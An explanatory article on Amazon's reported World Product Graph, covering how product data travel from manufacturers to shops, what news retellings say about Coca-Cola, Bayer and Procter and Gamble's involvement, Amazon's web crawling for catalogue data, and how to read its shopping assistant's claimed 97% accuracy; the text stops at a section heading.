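# Why Coca-Cola, Bayer and Procter and Gamble would supply product data to Amazon's World Product Graph

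## How do product data get from a manufacturer to a shopper?

Product data are the facts that describe an item for sale, such as its name, size, ingredients, uses and pictures. An online shop needs them to build a page for the item, and a search service or an AI system needs them to find the item and answer questions about it. Most of these facts start with the manufacturer. They usually pass through several other companies before a shopper reads them, and each company keeps its own copy. In *Amazon is reportedly working on a database*, Chen (2026) wrote that Amazon is gathering product data into one database of virtually every item for sale, including items it does not sell. Coca-Cola, Bayer and Procter and Gamble reportedly have a part in the project, which is called the World Product Graph. The example of a single packaged product shows which data such companies could supply and which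 they could not.

Suppose a food company makes honey oat bars and sells them in boxes of six. It also makes an almond variety and a box of twelve. The data about the box of six fall into four kinds, and no single company holds all four.

| Kind of data | For the box of oat bars | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Brand, product name, pack size, the number behind the barcode | The manufacturer sets these, and shops keep copies |
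| Description | Ingredients, allergens, nutrition facts, uses, warnings, pictures | The manufacturer, which writes the label; shops keep copies and sometimes photograph the pack themselves |
| Relations | The almond variety, the box of twelve; for other products, refills and compatible parts | The manufacturer for its own range; a retailer can add links between brands from what people buy together |
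| Commercial data | Shelf price, stock, sales | Each retailer for its own shop; the manufacturer knows its wholesale price and what it shipped |

The manufacturer can tell Amazon what is in the bars, but not how many boxes a rival supermarket sold last week, unless it has bought or negotiated for that information. It may not even know which version of the bars that supermarket has on its shelves. In April 2023, the US Food and Drug Administration asked about online food labels in *Food Labeling in Online Grocery Shopping* (2023). Nine trade associations of food makers and grocers replied in *Food and Beverage Industry Comments on FDA-2023-N-0624-0002* (2023) that manufacturers cannot see whether a retailer has used up its stock of an older recipe.

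A product feed is a file or connection that sends product data to another company and keeps them up to date. It often mixes the four kinds of data. OpenAI's *Product feed schema* gives a sample record for a blue ceramic mug. The mug's maker could supply the title, description, brand and picture link, but the seller's name, the price of 18 dollars and the stock status can come only from whoever is selling the mug.

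### The number behind the barcode

Two shops may list the same product under different names. A computer can match the listings by the Global Trade Item Number (GTIN), the number encoded in the barcode. GS1, the non-profit organisation that runs the barcode system, licenses these numbers to companies, and GS1 UK's *The GTIN management handbook* explains their parts.

Suppose the oat bars carry the number 5012345678900. The manufacturer's prefix is 501234567, and its first three digits, 501, show that GS1's British office licensed the number. The next three digits, 890, identify this box within the manufacturer's range. The last is a check digit. To calculate it, a company multiplies the first twelve digits alternately by 1 and 3, adds up the results, and picks the digit that brings the total to a multiple of ten. Here the total is already 90, so the check digit is 0. If a clerk mistypes one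 digit, the number will fail this test. GS1 UK explains that the number is a key with which a company looks up the item's record in a database. The number itself doesn't describe the bars.

That makes it important to know when a changed product needs a new key. GS1's *Declared formulation or functionality* requires a new GTIN for a new recipe if it both changes information that the law requires on the pack and is one that the brand owner expects shoppers or trading partners to tell from the old version. Adding nuts meets both conditions. According to GS1 UK's handbook, a slight change in salt does not require a new GTIN, but any change in the declared contents does, even cutting a pack of nappies from twelve to ten.

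The second condition leaves room for judgement. If the maker of the oat bars replaces sunflower oil with rapeseed oil, the printed ingredient list changes, but the maker may reasonably think that nobody needs to tell the two versions apart. It then keeps the old number, which now identifies both recipes. Companies also have commercial reasons to avoid a new number. The handbook lists some they often cite, including the fees shops charge to list a product and the sales lost in the changeover.

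### A changed ingredient on its way to the shop

If the manufacturer adds almond butter to the honey bars, they contain a new allergen and clearly need a new label and a new GTIN. The manufacturer updates its own records first. It can then send the change through the Global Data Synchronisation Network, which GS1 runs for this purpose.

GS1's *How does the GDSN work?* describes the route. The manufacturer uploads the new record to a data pool, a certified database of its choice. The pool sends a few basic facts to a central directory, the GS1 Global Registry, which also stores the full record's location. A supermarket that wants the record subscribes to it through its own data pool. The two pools then synchronise, and later changes pass between them automatically. Salsify, which runs a certified pool, says there are more than fifty.

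Salsify is also a feed syndicator, a firm that sends a company's product data to many shops and search services. Manufacturers use syndicators because shops want the data in different forms, and the forms keep changing. Amazon, for example, regularly reviews the attributes it asks for and schedules updates for the last week of every month, according to its *Listings FAQ*.

GS1's *How GDSN works* describes companies that have joined its network and subscribed to each other's records, all of which have access to the same continuously refreshed data. This is compatible with the trade associations' 2023 comment that no single system for tracking updated product information was in use across the supply chain. Even when companies have synchronised their databases, the retailer, or a firm that runs its online shop, still decides what to display on the web page.

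According to the associations, someone at the retailer or at an outside firm often has to photograph each item, record its details and upload them, and errors arise when people enter the data or when the outside firm fails to pass on an update. The same product may also be made with slightly different recipes in different regions or by different contract manufacturers, and two factories that follow the same recipe may need different "may contain" warnings.

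Old stock adds a delay that better data cannot remove. After a recipe change, retailers take months to sell what they already have, and the time varies by store. The Institute of Food Technologists (2023) pointed out that the new label may be online while the old bars are still in the warehouse. For someone with a nut allergy, it is worse if the old label is online and the new bars are on sale. If the new recipe has its own GTIN, a shop can keep two records and match each to the right boxes. It cannot do this with the change of oil, because both versions have the same GTIN. The associations wrote that most companies deal with allergens by showing the version that contains them. Shops commonly add a notice telling shoppers to read the pack.

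The associations were asking the FDA for flexible rules, so they had a reason to stress the difficulties. But the Institute of Food Technologists, a scientific society, described the same lag and added that it is unclear to companies who must update a page and by when. Greenthal, Marx and colleagues (2024) wrote *Navigating the online food environment* for a consumer group that wants stricter disclosure, and they took the industry's complaint about missing standards seriously enough to ask the FDA for guidance on it.

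In *Disclosure of mandatory and voluntary nutrition labelling information* (2024), Sharib, Pomeranz and colleagues checked sixty common foods and drinks at ten large US online retailers, including Amazon, between January and August 2022. They looked for the facts that US law requires on a pack: nutrition, ingredients, allergens and, for fruit drinks, the percentage of juice. On average, each fact was present, legible and easy to reach for only 35.1% of items. The best retailer managed over 85% and the worst under 10%, but the paper does not name either. About 84% of the facts were somewhere on the page, though shoppers often had to scroll or click to find them. Much of the shortfall therefore came from how retailers laid out their pages, which better data from manufacturers would not have fixed. The researchers did not test whether the facts on the page matched those on the box, so their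 figures don't show how often pages are out of date.

### Suppliers, sellers and the Amazon page

Updating product data is further complicated on Amazon because several companies may be supplying the same bars. Amazon's *Terminology* separates them into two groups. A vendor supplies goods that Amazon itself sells to shoppers, usually by selling them to Amazon wholesale and shipping them to Amazon's warehouses. A seller sells its own goods on Amazon's marketplace and either ships them itself or pays Amazon to do so. The maker of the oat bars could be either. A distributor could also be a vendor, and a small shop that bought a pallet of the bars could be a seller. Marketplace sellers accounted for 61% of the units customers bought from Amazon in the second quarter of 2026.

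A vendor deals with Amazon as a supplier deals with a large customer. It can send Amazon a new ingredient list through a data connection, but it cannot raise the price of an existing item that way. Amazon's *Listings FAQ* directs vendors seeking a price increase to their vendor manager, the Amazon employee who handles their account.

Everyone who offers the bars shares one product page. Amazon's *Product detail page rules* forbid duplicate pages and reusing an old page for a new version of a product, so the almond-butter recipe should get its own page. Amazon assembles each page from what suppliers send in. Brand owners rank highest, according to the *Listings FAQ*, but it also warns vendors that an edit may be processed successfully and never appear, especially where Amazon already has a listing. If several companies with a brand's authority to edit its page disagree, Amazon will not mediate,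 but an automatic system may choose between them using factors such as sales volume, refund rate and customer feedback. Stibo Systems' *Amazon - Updating website content*, a feed syndicator's help page, says that Amazon makes the final decision and that sending an update through the syndicator does not guarantee a change.

Amazon also edits pages on its own initiative. In February 2026 it launched a tool that lets brand owners review these edits. An Amazon staff member introduced the tool on the company's seller forum (Dougal_Amazon, in *Engage With Amazon*), and one seller replied that there were a few thousand changes to check. The seller said most were minor, but that Amazon had changed "Ultraviolet Light Protection" to three different phrases on different listings. This single complaint doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show why a brand might want Amazon to treat the brand's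 own facts as authoritative.

### From a list to a graph

A page describes one item. A product graph is a database that stores many items, their attributes and the relations between them. A very small one for the oat bars, before the change of recipe, could look like this:

```
Almond bars, box of 6    -- contains -->        almonds
Honey bars, box of 6     -- contains -->        oats, honey, sunflower oil
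Honey bars, box of 6     -- variety of -->      Almond bars, box of 6
Honey bars, box of 12    -- larger pack of -->  Honey bars, box of 6
almonds                  -- kind of -->         tree nuts
```

Suppose a shopper who usually buys the almond bars is expecting a guest who cannot eat tree nuts, and wants something from the same range. A computer can follow the "variety of" link from the almond bars to the honey bars, check whether any of their ingredients is a kind of tree nut, and, finding none, suggest the honey bars. It could not do this with a plain list that has one row per product and the ingredients in a cell of text. Such a list has no link between the two varieties, and a search for "tree nuts" would miss the almond bars because their cell contains only the word "almonds". Somebody could add columns for the range and for tree nuts, but they would have to foresee every such question.

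After the recipe change, the new box of honey bars needs its own entry, with a link to almonds. If the update is late and a shop ships the new box while the graph holds only the old entry, the computer will recommend bars containing almonds to someone who asked to avoid them. A missing link may mean either that the bars contain no nuts or that nobody has supplied the data.

Amazon has worked on graphs of this kind for years. Around 2018 it explained one using a similar problem, finding a gluten-free yogurt for a visiting aunt with coeliac disease, and said the graph would also connect products with ideas such as a picnic or a summer barbecue. *Machine Knowledge* (2020), a survey of large databases of facts, describes a simpler structure than the one drawn above. Products on one side are linked to properties such as brand, flavour and ingredient on the other, and an AI system named AutoKnow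 fills in much of the content.

### Answering a question and placing an order

Shoppers increasingly ask such questions of a shopping assistant, an AI system that answers them in conversation. Amazon's is Alexa for Shopping, formerly Rufus. A shopping agent searches for products on the shopper's behalf and may also buy them. The same product can be an assistant or an agent, depending on what the shopper asks it to do.

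Answering a shopper's question and placing an order require different data. To say whether an oat bar contains almonds, an assistant needs only an accurate and current ingredient list, which the manufacturer has. To order a box, an agent also needs today's price and a shop with the bars in stock. That information has to come from a retailer unless the manufacturer runs its own shop. OpenAI gives companies that send it a product feed separate settings for search and checkout. An item can appear in search by default, but checkout stays off until the company turns it on.

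## What has been reported about the three companies?

On 13 November 2026, Reuters reported that Amazon was planning the World Product Graph, citing an internal Amazon document and unnamed people who know about the project. Other outlets repeated the story within hours, and everything publicly known about the three companies' part in the project appears to come from the Reuters report. The most detailed retelling is 东方财富网's *亚马逊被曝酝酿“世界商品图谱”计划 拟收录全球几乎所有在售商品数据* (2026), which the Chinese financial site took from the news agency Cailianshe. It credits "media" without naming Reuters, but its details largely match those in *Секретный план* (2026) by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ, which names Reuters.

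### What Amazon reportedly plans

According to 东方财富网, Amazon would gather data on nearly every item for sale. Some brands and retailers, including Coca-Cola and Bayer, would supply data continuously, and Amazon would collect more by crawling, or automatically taking information from, other retailers' websites. "Continuously" suggests a product feed rather than a single handover of files, though the retellings do not describe the technical arrangement.

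The document argues that Amazon cannot be the default place for every purchase while customers have to leave it to do their research on Google, brands' own websites and review sites. In the Chinese version of this passage, customers leave to research the relations between products, which would explain why Amazon wants a graph and not just a longer catalogue. The Russian version mentions only products, so the detail about relations may come from the translation.

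ПРАЙМ also reported that Amazon hopes to take product searches from Google, respond to Walmart's growth and hold off other companies' shopping agents, some of which it has already blocked from its site. People familiar with the project expected that if Amazon had the largest product database, such agents would have to come to it to find products, which would help protect its advertising business.

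These are all Amazon's reasons. Neither retelling gives a reason for Coca-Cola, Bayer or Procter and Gamble to take part, so readers have to infer their motives.

ПРАЙМ presented 1 October 2027 as the planned launch date. According to 东方财富网, however, the document is written as a press release, and this is the release date its writers gave it. Amazon teams often draft a press release for a product before they build it, to work out what customers would get from it. The date is therefore when the writers imagined announcing the World Product Graph, which is weaker than a commitment to finish it by then. *Amazon plant offenbar Produktdatenbank für die Suche mit KI-Agenten* (2026), from the German trade site RETAIL-NEWS, also describes Amazon as still examining the idea and the launch as open.

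There are signs that Amazon had begun work on the project. ПРАЙМ reported that Robert Tekiela, a vice president in Amazon's Selection and Catalog Systems division, was in charge of it. People familiar with the matter said Amazon was moving staff to the project but might still change or drop it for financial or other reasons.

### What each company has reportedly done

Coca-Cola makes soft drinks, Bayer makes medicines and farm products, and Procter and Gamble makes household goods such as nappies and detergent. Reuters did not describe all three as being in the same position, but this distinction is easy to lose because other outlets made the claims firmer as they repeated them. InternetUA's *Таємний план Amazon* (2026) is a third-hand account, based on a report by another Ukrainian site, Delo, which relied on Reuters.

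| Retelling | Coca-Cola and Bayer | Procter and Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 东方财富网, 13 November | Have agreed to supply data | Held a "CEO-level" summit with Amazon to discuss a pilot |
| ПРАЙМ, 13 November | Have already joined the project | Held a "CEO-level" summit with Amazon |
| InternetUA, 14 November | Have signed data-sharing agreements | Is working with Amazon in a test |

The first row is the most cautious and specific, and the safest to rely on. "Agreed" could mean a signed contract or just a promise made in a meeting. "Joined" suggests that the companies are already taking part, and "signed" suggests that there is a contract. The fuller accounts don't support either of these stronger claims.

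The reports disagree on whether Procter and Gamble's trial has begun. According to the Chinese account, the two companies had met to discuss a trial, and Procter and Gamble could still have declined. According to the Ukrainian account, the test is under way. The phrase "CEO-level" does not establish that the two chief executives attended the meeting, but it does suggest that Amazon considered the matter too important to leave to the staff who handle Procter and Gamble's account.

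The Chinese wording also implies that companies other than Coca-Cola and Bayer agreed, but it doesn't name them. None of the three retellings in the table gives a date for the agreements or the summit. Both must have taken place before the November 2026 report, but it could have been weeks or many months before.

It is also unclear how much the agreements would change. All three companies' products are already sold on Amazon, and companies that supply Amazon already send it data on the items they supply. Coca-Cola might have agreed only to let Amazon copy these existing records into a new database, or it might have agreed to send data on its whole range, including drinks that Amazon has never stocked. The second would be a much larger step, but either would fit the statement that Coca-Cola agreed to supply data.

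### Amazon's reply and the companies' silence

Amazon told Reuters that drafts and outdated documents often give an incomplete picture, and that brainstorming documents do not necessarily reflect its current plans. InternetUA shortened this to say that the document is an outdated brainstorming draft. Amazon's wording in the fuller versions is more general, though it probably wanted readers to draw that conclusion. It did not specify which parts were out of date.

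In these accounts, Amazon did not call the document a forgery or deny that Coca-Cola and Bayer had agreed to supply data. Its only specific objection was that the document's information on the quality of Amazon's shopping assistant was badly out of date. The company put the assistant's accuracy at about 97%. This suggests that at least part of the document was not recent, so the agreements may have lapsed or become firmer since it was written.

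The reply is weak evidence either way, because a company asked about an unannounced product has good reason to play down the plan whether it has abandoned the project or is about to expand it.

The Chinese, Russian and Ukrainian retellings contain no comment from Coca-Cola, Bayer or Procter and Gamble. Neither these companies nor Amazon appear to have made any further public statement about the project by early December 2026. Their silence doesn't confirm the report, because companies rarely discuss their arrangements with a large retailer in public, and these three may have promised Amazon not to.

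### The terms nobody has published

Even if Coca-Cola and Bayer have firm agreements, their terms have not been made public. The table below shows how much two agreements could differ and still fit the reported facts. The examples are hypothetical, and no outlet has reported any of them as actual terms.

| Undisclosed term | A narrow agreement | A broad agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Data fields | Facts already printed on the pack, and pictures of it | Also unpublished facts, such as planned products or wholesale prices |
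| Countries and brands | One brand in one country | Every brand in every country where the company sells |
| Payment | Neither side pays | Amazon pays, or offers something else of value |
| Exclusivity | The company may send the same data to anyone | The company may not send them to Amazon's rivals |
| Permitted uses | Answering shoppers' questions | Also training AI systems or planning Amazon's own products |
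| Withdrawal | The company can stop and have its data deleted | Amazon may keep everything it has received |

How much these terms matter depends on which data the manufacturer supplies. An exclusive agreement would achieve little if it covered only what is printed on the label, because a rival could buy the product and copy the label. It would matter far more if the manufacturer also supplied facts that are not public. Similarly, a manufacturer would concede much more by granting a broad right to use details of next year's products than by granting the same right for an ingredient list.

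A right to withdraw might only let the manufacturer stop sending updates, or it might also let the manufacturer make Amazon delete the data it already has. If the manufacturer could only stop the updates, the old records would stay in the database and gradually become wrong. Amazon could, for example, go on showing the old recipe for the oat bars after the manufacturer had added almonds. The manufacturer might then feel obliged to keep supplying data even if it no longer wanted to.

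It is also not known whether the companies have separate contracts for the World Product Graph. They may have agreed to extend the terms under which they already supply Amazon. If so, those terms could settle some of the questions in the table.

### How much weight can the document bear?

Within three days, the story had appeared in at least five languages. Seyfferth (2026), in *Amazon will Daten zu jedem Produkt der Welt sammeln*, attributed the plan to Reuters, RETAIL-NEWS referred to media reports, and Chen described the database as something Amazon was "reportedly" working on. These articles do not independently confirm the story, so if Reuters misunderstood a sentence in the document, every later article could repeat the mistake. Where the articles disagree, as they do about Procter and Gamble, the most likely cause is loose retelling rather than a second source.

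The document very likely exists, because Reuters cited its contents and Amazon mentioned drafts in its response. Unnamed people who spoke to Reuters separately supported the claim that Amazon was assigning staff to the project. The agreements with Coca-Cola and Bayer are less well supported, because the retellings base them only on the document, in which Amazon employees described other companies' decisions.

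This is harder to judge because part of the document is written as a press release for October 2027, describing a future in which the project has succeeded. If Coca-Cola and Bayer were named in that part, they could be partners the writers hoped to have by then. The passage on Procter and Gamble looks like a note on actual progress, since a press release announcing a finished product would not mention a meeting about a possible pilot. The sentence about Coca-Cola and Bayer may belong to the same kind of note, but it is unclear from the retellings where in the document it appeared.

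The writers' interests matter too. Employees who want staff and money for a project have a reason to overstate its partners' commitment. But inventing an agreement with a company as large as Coca-Cola would be risky, because their superiors could easily ask the people at Amazon who deal with Coca-Cola.

Amazon had therefore probably discussed product data with all three companies, and its employees probably thought Coca-Cola and Bayer were willing to supply it. The document does not show that Coca-Cola or Bayer has sent Amazon any data for the World Product Graph, or that Procter and Gamble has agreed to do so.

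## Why would Amazon need manufacturers' data if it can crawl the web?

Amazon was collecting product data from other companies' websites well before the World Product Graph became public. In July 2025, Business Insider reported on a programme called Project Starfish, citing an internal Amazon document from late 2024. AI models would combine information about a product from several outside sources into one description. According to Fox News, Amazon wanted to crawl 200,000 brand websites and map their content to its own catalogue. If this worked well, Amazon would have little reason to ask Coca-Cola for product data, since information such as a cola's ingredients is already public.

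Before 2025 began, the document forecast that Starfish would bring in $7.5 billion of extra sales that year. Amazon does not appear to have published a measured result. The nearest measurements come from another company, a large cross-border shopping site that added generative AI to seven parts of its business. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports randomised experiments on that site, in which the effect on sales ranged from nothing detectable to a rise of 16.3%, depending on the use. AI-written product descriptions were among the more successful uses, according to Columbia Business School's summary. In the experiments on descriptions and search, sales to inexperienced buyers rose by up to 8%, while sales to experienced buyers did not change.

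Better product pages can therefore sell more goods, at least to some shoppers. But the experiments did not compare crawled data with manufacturers' data, and they don't indicate whether $7.5 billion was realistic.

### From a web page to a catalogue entry

Amazon's engineers have published several accounts of using language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in the company's catalogue. None is explicitly about Starfish, so the steps below are a reconstruction of how a crawled page probably becomes part of a product record.

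To use product information from the web, Amazon first has to collect the pages that contain it. *Going beyond AI assistants*, an article from Amazon's cloud computing division, AWS, describes a tool launched in 2024 that gathers product information from brand websites and other sources. Sellers can also give the tool a web address, a picture or a spreadsheet.

Next, Amazon has to work out which catalogue item the page describes. This is easy if the page shows a GTIN. Otherwise, a computer has to compare names, sizes and pictures, and the box of six oat bars looks much like the box of twelve. The engineers' articles barely cover this step, although a mistake here carries through to every later one.

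The models then extract attributes from the text, more than fifty for some listings, but they can misread ordinary words. In an example from AWS, the "capacity" of a knife block is its number of slots, but a model may take it to mean the block's dimensions. A model may also mistake the brand name "Fit Wear" for a description of style. The engineers dealt with such cases by rewriting the models' instructions and training the models further.

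AWS's *How the Amazon.com Catalog Team built self-learning generative AI at scale* describes a system for resolving conflicts. Several small models process the same product, with some extracting attributes and others checking the results for faults. If the models agree, the system stores the answer. Otherwise, it uses a larger, more expensive model that can also draw on customer reviews, reasons for returns and the seller's history. The larger model resolves the disagreement and writes a general lesson, which the system adds to the small models' instructions for similar products.

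Agreement between the models is good evidence that they have read the page correctly, but much weaker evidence that the page is right. If a supermarket's website still shows the old recipe for the honey oat bars, two models can give the same wrong answer, that the bars contain no almonds, when the current recipe includes them.

Amazon also uses statistics to standardize product data. Sellers of wireless headphones may write "Bluetooth", "BT" or "BT 5.1", and Amazon Science's *Using LLMs to improve Amazon product listings* explains that the most frequent value is usually the best standard. But "stainless steel" is more common than "440 stainless steel" and less precise, so the researchers instruct the model to preserve the rarer term's detail. Frequency is also a poor guide to facts peculiar to one product, since a particular oat bar may contain almonds even if most do not.

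After that, the models fill gaps, such as a missing title or attribute. One model writes and another checks for invented details, a step AWS considers critical for safety hazards and technical specifications. The seller can then approve or edit the draft. More than 900,000 sellers had used the tool, and they accepted nearly 80% of its drafts with minimal edits. That figure is not an accuracy rate, because a busy seller may approve a draft without reading it closely. Still, sellers usually know their own products, so their approval is a useful check. Amazon doesn't have that check when it crawls the website of a company that never asked to appear in its shop.

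Finally, Amazon tests whether the new data help. Amazon Science's *Evaluating the helpfulness of AI-enhanced catalogue data* explains that Amazon shows the changed page to some customers and the old page to others. Where it cannot run such an experiment, it uses a model to estimate how the products would have sold without the change, allowing for trends and seasons. This estimate is called a "synthetic twin". For example, if Amazon adds details to the pages of a thousand headphones and their sales then rise above the estimate, it attributes the difference to the new details.

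The article gives no sales figures. *Catalog AI*, a programming tutorial that summarises a Harvard Business Review article on Amazon's system, says that most of the early output was unreliable and only a small fraction improved sales or similar results. Amazon responded with automatic filters and more experiments.

An experiment of this kind can show that shoppers respond to a statement, but not that the statement is true. If a page wrongly describes the oat bars as free of nuts, more people may buy them. The catalogue system also learns from returns and bad reviews, but Amazon receives these only after a customer has bought the wrong product. That may be tolerable when the error is a lamp's colour, but an undisclosed allergen could harm someone before the page is corrected.

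### What happened when Amazon listed other shops' products

Even a crawler that reads every page correctly cannot collect facts that nobody has published, and some of the label facts that Sharib and colleagues looked for were missing from the retailers' pages. Websites can also block crawlers. The Information reported that many sites blocked the shopping agents that OpenAI and Google released in 2025, and that the agents that got through struggled to shop accurately. OpenAI has since turned to exchanging data directly with retailers, while Amazon still sends agents to other companies' sites.

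In December 2025, owners of small online shops began to complain publicly about the results. Their products were appearing in Amazon's app through Shop Direct, a programme that shows products sold on other companies' websites. Some had a "Buy for Me" button. According to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon’s AI agents spark backlash from retailers after listing their products* (2026), this button sends an AI agent to buy the item from the other shop, using the payment and delivery details the customer has given Amazon. Amazon had confirmed to Business Insider that Starfish supported Buy for Me, so the complaints are rare outside evidence of how well Starfish's data worked.

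Two of the businesses were Bobo Design Studio and Hitchcock Paper. PPC Land, a trade site about online advertising, reported that listings showed old prices and out-of-stock items. Value Added Resource's *Amazon’s “Buy For Me” Agentic AI Sparks Backlash* reproduced a post by one shop owner who also objected to AI-generated pictures that did not belong to the shop. eWeek's *Amazon’s AI Shopping Tool Faces Retailer Backlash Over Website Scraping* reported that some owners received orders for products they did not sell. The most likely causes are a wrong match, an old page or an invented detail, but the complaints do not show which.

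The owners objected mainly that nobody had asked them. The post says that shops could not opt out. Amazon replied that they could, and Shopifreaks' *Amazon agentic AI sparks backlash from small businesses* (2026) reported that they had to email to do so. Both sides may have been describing the same arrangement, since owners who had never heard of the programme were unlikely to know how to leave it. Amazon called the feature a test that helped customers discover brands it did not stock.

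Businesses' complaints show that serious errors reached shoppers and shops, but they don't show how common the errors were. According to IBTimes UK's *Amazon's AI Hypocrisy*, more than 180 businesses had reported unauthorised listings when Buy for Me covered over half a million products. Those businesses were complaining about consent, and some may not have found mistakes. Other owners may never have noticed that Amazon was listing their products.

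A small brand that sells from its own website knows its prices and stock, so it could have corrected all of these errors. Coca-Cola could correct the pictures of its products, but not a supermarket's prices or stock. Its agreement would still remove the objection about consent for any data it supplied.

### What does 97% accuracy measure?

Errors in the catalogue matter more when an assistant repeats them in its answers. Until May 2026, shoppers had to click an icon to use Rufus. Its successor, Alexa for Shopping, responds to some searches by default, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026), so shoppers may now receive AI answers without asking for them.

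According to InternetUA, the leaked document on the World Product Graph criticized the assistant for still making factual errors and needing a lot of computing power, problems that a complete product database was supposed to help with. Amazon replied that the assistant was about 97% accurate, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing what the company counted.

The percentage could refer to whole answers or to single facts. Suppose each fact is correct 97% of the time and an answer needs five of them. If the errors are independent, about 86% of answers (0.97⁵) will be entirely correct. If Amazon instead meant that 97% of five-fact answers were entirely correct, each fact would have to be right about 99.4% of the time. Amazon could describe either assistant as 97% accurate, though the second would make far fewer mistakes.

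The score also depends on what the graders compared the answers with. If the product page leaves out the almonds and the assistant repeats the page, a grader who checks only the page will mark the answer correct, even though checking the box would show it was wrong. Grading against the page tests whether the assistant repeats Amazon's data accurately, so a high score would not be a reason to forgo better data.

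The choice of questions can change the result just as much. "How many bars are in the box?" is easier to answer than "Will this filter fit my old coffee machine?" Amazon may also have counted incomplete answers as correct, or left out questions that the assistant declined to answer. Cawley (2026), in *Study*, reported a test in which ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity got shopping questions wrong 86% of the time. The gap between that result and Amazon's shows how much a shopping score can depend on who sets the questions and how they mark the answers. It doesn't show that Amazon's assistant is several times better than these four, because the tests were different.

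Even on the most favourable reading, 3% would mean a lot of mistakes at Amazon's size. Amazon says the assistant has more than 300 million customers. If each asked one question and 3% of the answers were wrong, more than nine million people would receive a wrong answer.

Better data could also help with the separate complaint about cost. According to Amazon, the assistant draws on the catalogue, customer reviews, shoppers' questions and the wider web. If the catalogue has a reliable entry for allergens, the assistant can look it up. Otherwise it may have to search for several pages, read them and decide which to believe, and each step uses computing power. ZenML's *Scaling an AI-Powered Conversational Shopping Assistant to 250 Million Users* describes a design that balances accuracy against speed and cost, so Amazon cannot just use its most powerful model for every question.

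Clearer data from manufacturers could save Amazon money if its catalogue system needed the large model less often. Suppose, for illustration, that two small models cost one unit each to run on an attribute, and the large model, used only when they disagree, costs 30. If the small models disagree 10% of the time, the average cost is 2 + 0.10 × 30, or 5 units. If clearer data reduce disagreements to 2%, the average falls to 2.6 units. These numbers are invented, as Amazon has not published the real figures. Amazon would also have to pay to connect manufacturers' feeds and translate their formats, which could offset part of the saving.

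### One answer that needs five facts

A manufacturer's data would improve only some parts of a shopping assistant's answer. Suppose a shopper wants oat bars that are in stock and cost less than five dollars, with no tree nuts, fewer than 150 calories each and at least six to a box. The manufacturer can supply the allergens, calories and pack size, which are on the label, but the assistant needs the price and stock from the shop.

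In this example, a crawled fact is correct 94% of the time and a supplied fact 98% of the time. Both figures are invented, and the errors are independent.

| Where the facts come from | Each label fact correct | Price and stock each correct | All five correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon crawls everything | 94% | 94% | 73% |
| The manufacturer supplies the label facts | 98% | 94% | 83% |
| The manufacturer and the shop both supply data | 98% | 98% | 90% |

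With crawled data alone, 27% of answers contain at least one error, although each fact looks fairly reliable by itself. Adding the manufacturer's data reduces this to 17%. Most of the remaining errors are in price and stock, and Amazon would need the shop's cooperation to remove them.

The benefit is greater if Amazon sells the bars itself, because it then knows the price and stock, and only the three label facts are in doubt. Under the same assumptions, manufacturers' data reduces the share of faulty answers from about 17% to 6%. But the World Product Graph's distinctive aim is to cover products that Amazon does not sell, and for those a manufacturer can supply only part of the answer.

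Real errors are unlikely to be independent. An out-of-date page may have both the wrong allergens and the wrong calories, and a page about a different product may be wrong on all five points. If the errors in crawled data always occurred together, 94% of answers would be fully correct, compared with 70% if they never did. Errors that occur together affect fewer answers but can be harder to notice, because an assistant that has confused the honey bars with another variety may give a consistent description of the wrong product.

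### What a manufacturer could add

Amazon could crawl the manufacturer's own website instead of a supermarket's, which would avoid some of these errors without any agreement. But with a product feed, the manufacturer could send a new ingredient list before the new bars reached the shops, attach the GTIN to every record, and include facts that its website leaves out.

| Problem with crawled data | What a manufacturer's feed could do |
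|---|---|
| A fact is missing from the page | Supply it, if the manufacturer has it and is willing to share it |
| The page is old | Send the change promptly, though shops may still be selling old stock |
| Amazon matches the page to the wrong product | Identify the product by its GTIN, which helps most if the shop's page shows the number too |
| A model invents a detail | Leave fewer gaps for the model to fill |
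| A shop's price or stock is wrong | Nothing, unless the manufacturer runs the shop |
| A claim about the product is false | Nothing, if the manufacturer is the one making the claim |

The last problem already occurs in data that companies submit to online shops. The News International's *Alexa, Sparky can spot fake 'made in USA' claims* (2026) described a study by a think tank led by Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. The study found that Amazon's and Walmart's assistants could often tell when a "Made in USA" claim conflicted with other information about the product, but that neither company used this ability to police such claims. Amazon disputed the study's conclusions, according to News 12's *Columbia report questions how Amazon, Walmart AI shopping tools handle* (2026). Because a company that supplies data wants its product to look good, Amazon should trust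 Procter and Gamble on the number of nappies in a pack but be more careful with a claim that they are the most absorbent on the market.

Three manufacturers, however large, also make only a small part of what is on sale. Amazon has wanted the rest since at least 2017, when its researchers were building "an authoritative knowledge graph for all products in the world", according to the abstract of their talk *Challenges and Innovations in Building a Product Knowledge Graph*. The obstacles they listed were thousands of kinds of product, a vast number of sources and a huge volume of new items every day. Luo, Han and colleagues note in *Using Large Language Models to Improve Product Information in E-commerce Catalogs* that a large catalogue can contain billions of products, far too many for people to correct by hand. Amazon could not sign agreements with the makers of all of them, which is presumably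 why the reported plan combines feeds with crawling.

Data from a few large manufacturers could make Amazon's crawling more accurate. Suppose Amazon crawls 1,000 facts about Procter and Gamble's products from supermarket websites and compares them with the company's own records. If 60 differ, Amazon can investigate whether its models misread the page, matched it to the wrong product or copied a supermarket's mistake. It might learn that one supermarket's site is usually months out of date, and then give that site less weight when it looks up soap from a small firm that supplies no data. None of the reports says that Amazon plans to do this. But Amazon would have a reason to want records even for products whose labels it can already read, because it needs some answers it knows are right to measure its crawler's mistakes.

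## What could a manufacturer gain by supplying data?

The motives of Coca-Cola, Bayer and Procter and Gamble are unknown, so this section considers what any manufacturer could gain from supplying better data. An assistant with an accurate record might make fewer false statements about the manufacturer's products and recommend them more often. Shoppers who know what they are buying might return fewer products and complain less. The manufacturer's staff might spend less time correcting listings. Extra recommendations could be worth the most money, but the evidence for them is the hardest to interpret because most experiments changed how a product was described, not which facts were available.

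### How many shoppers ask an AI?

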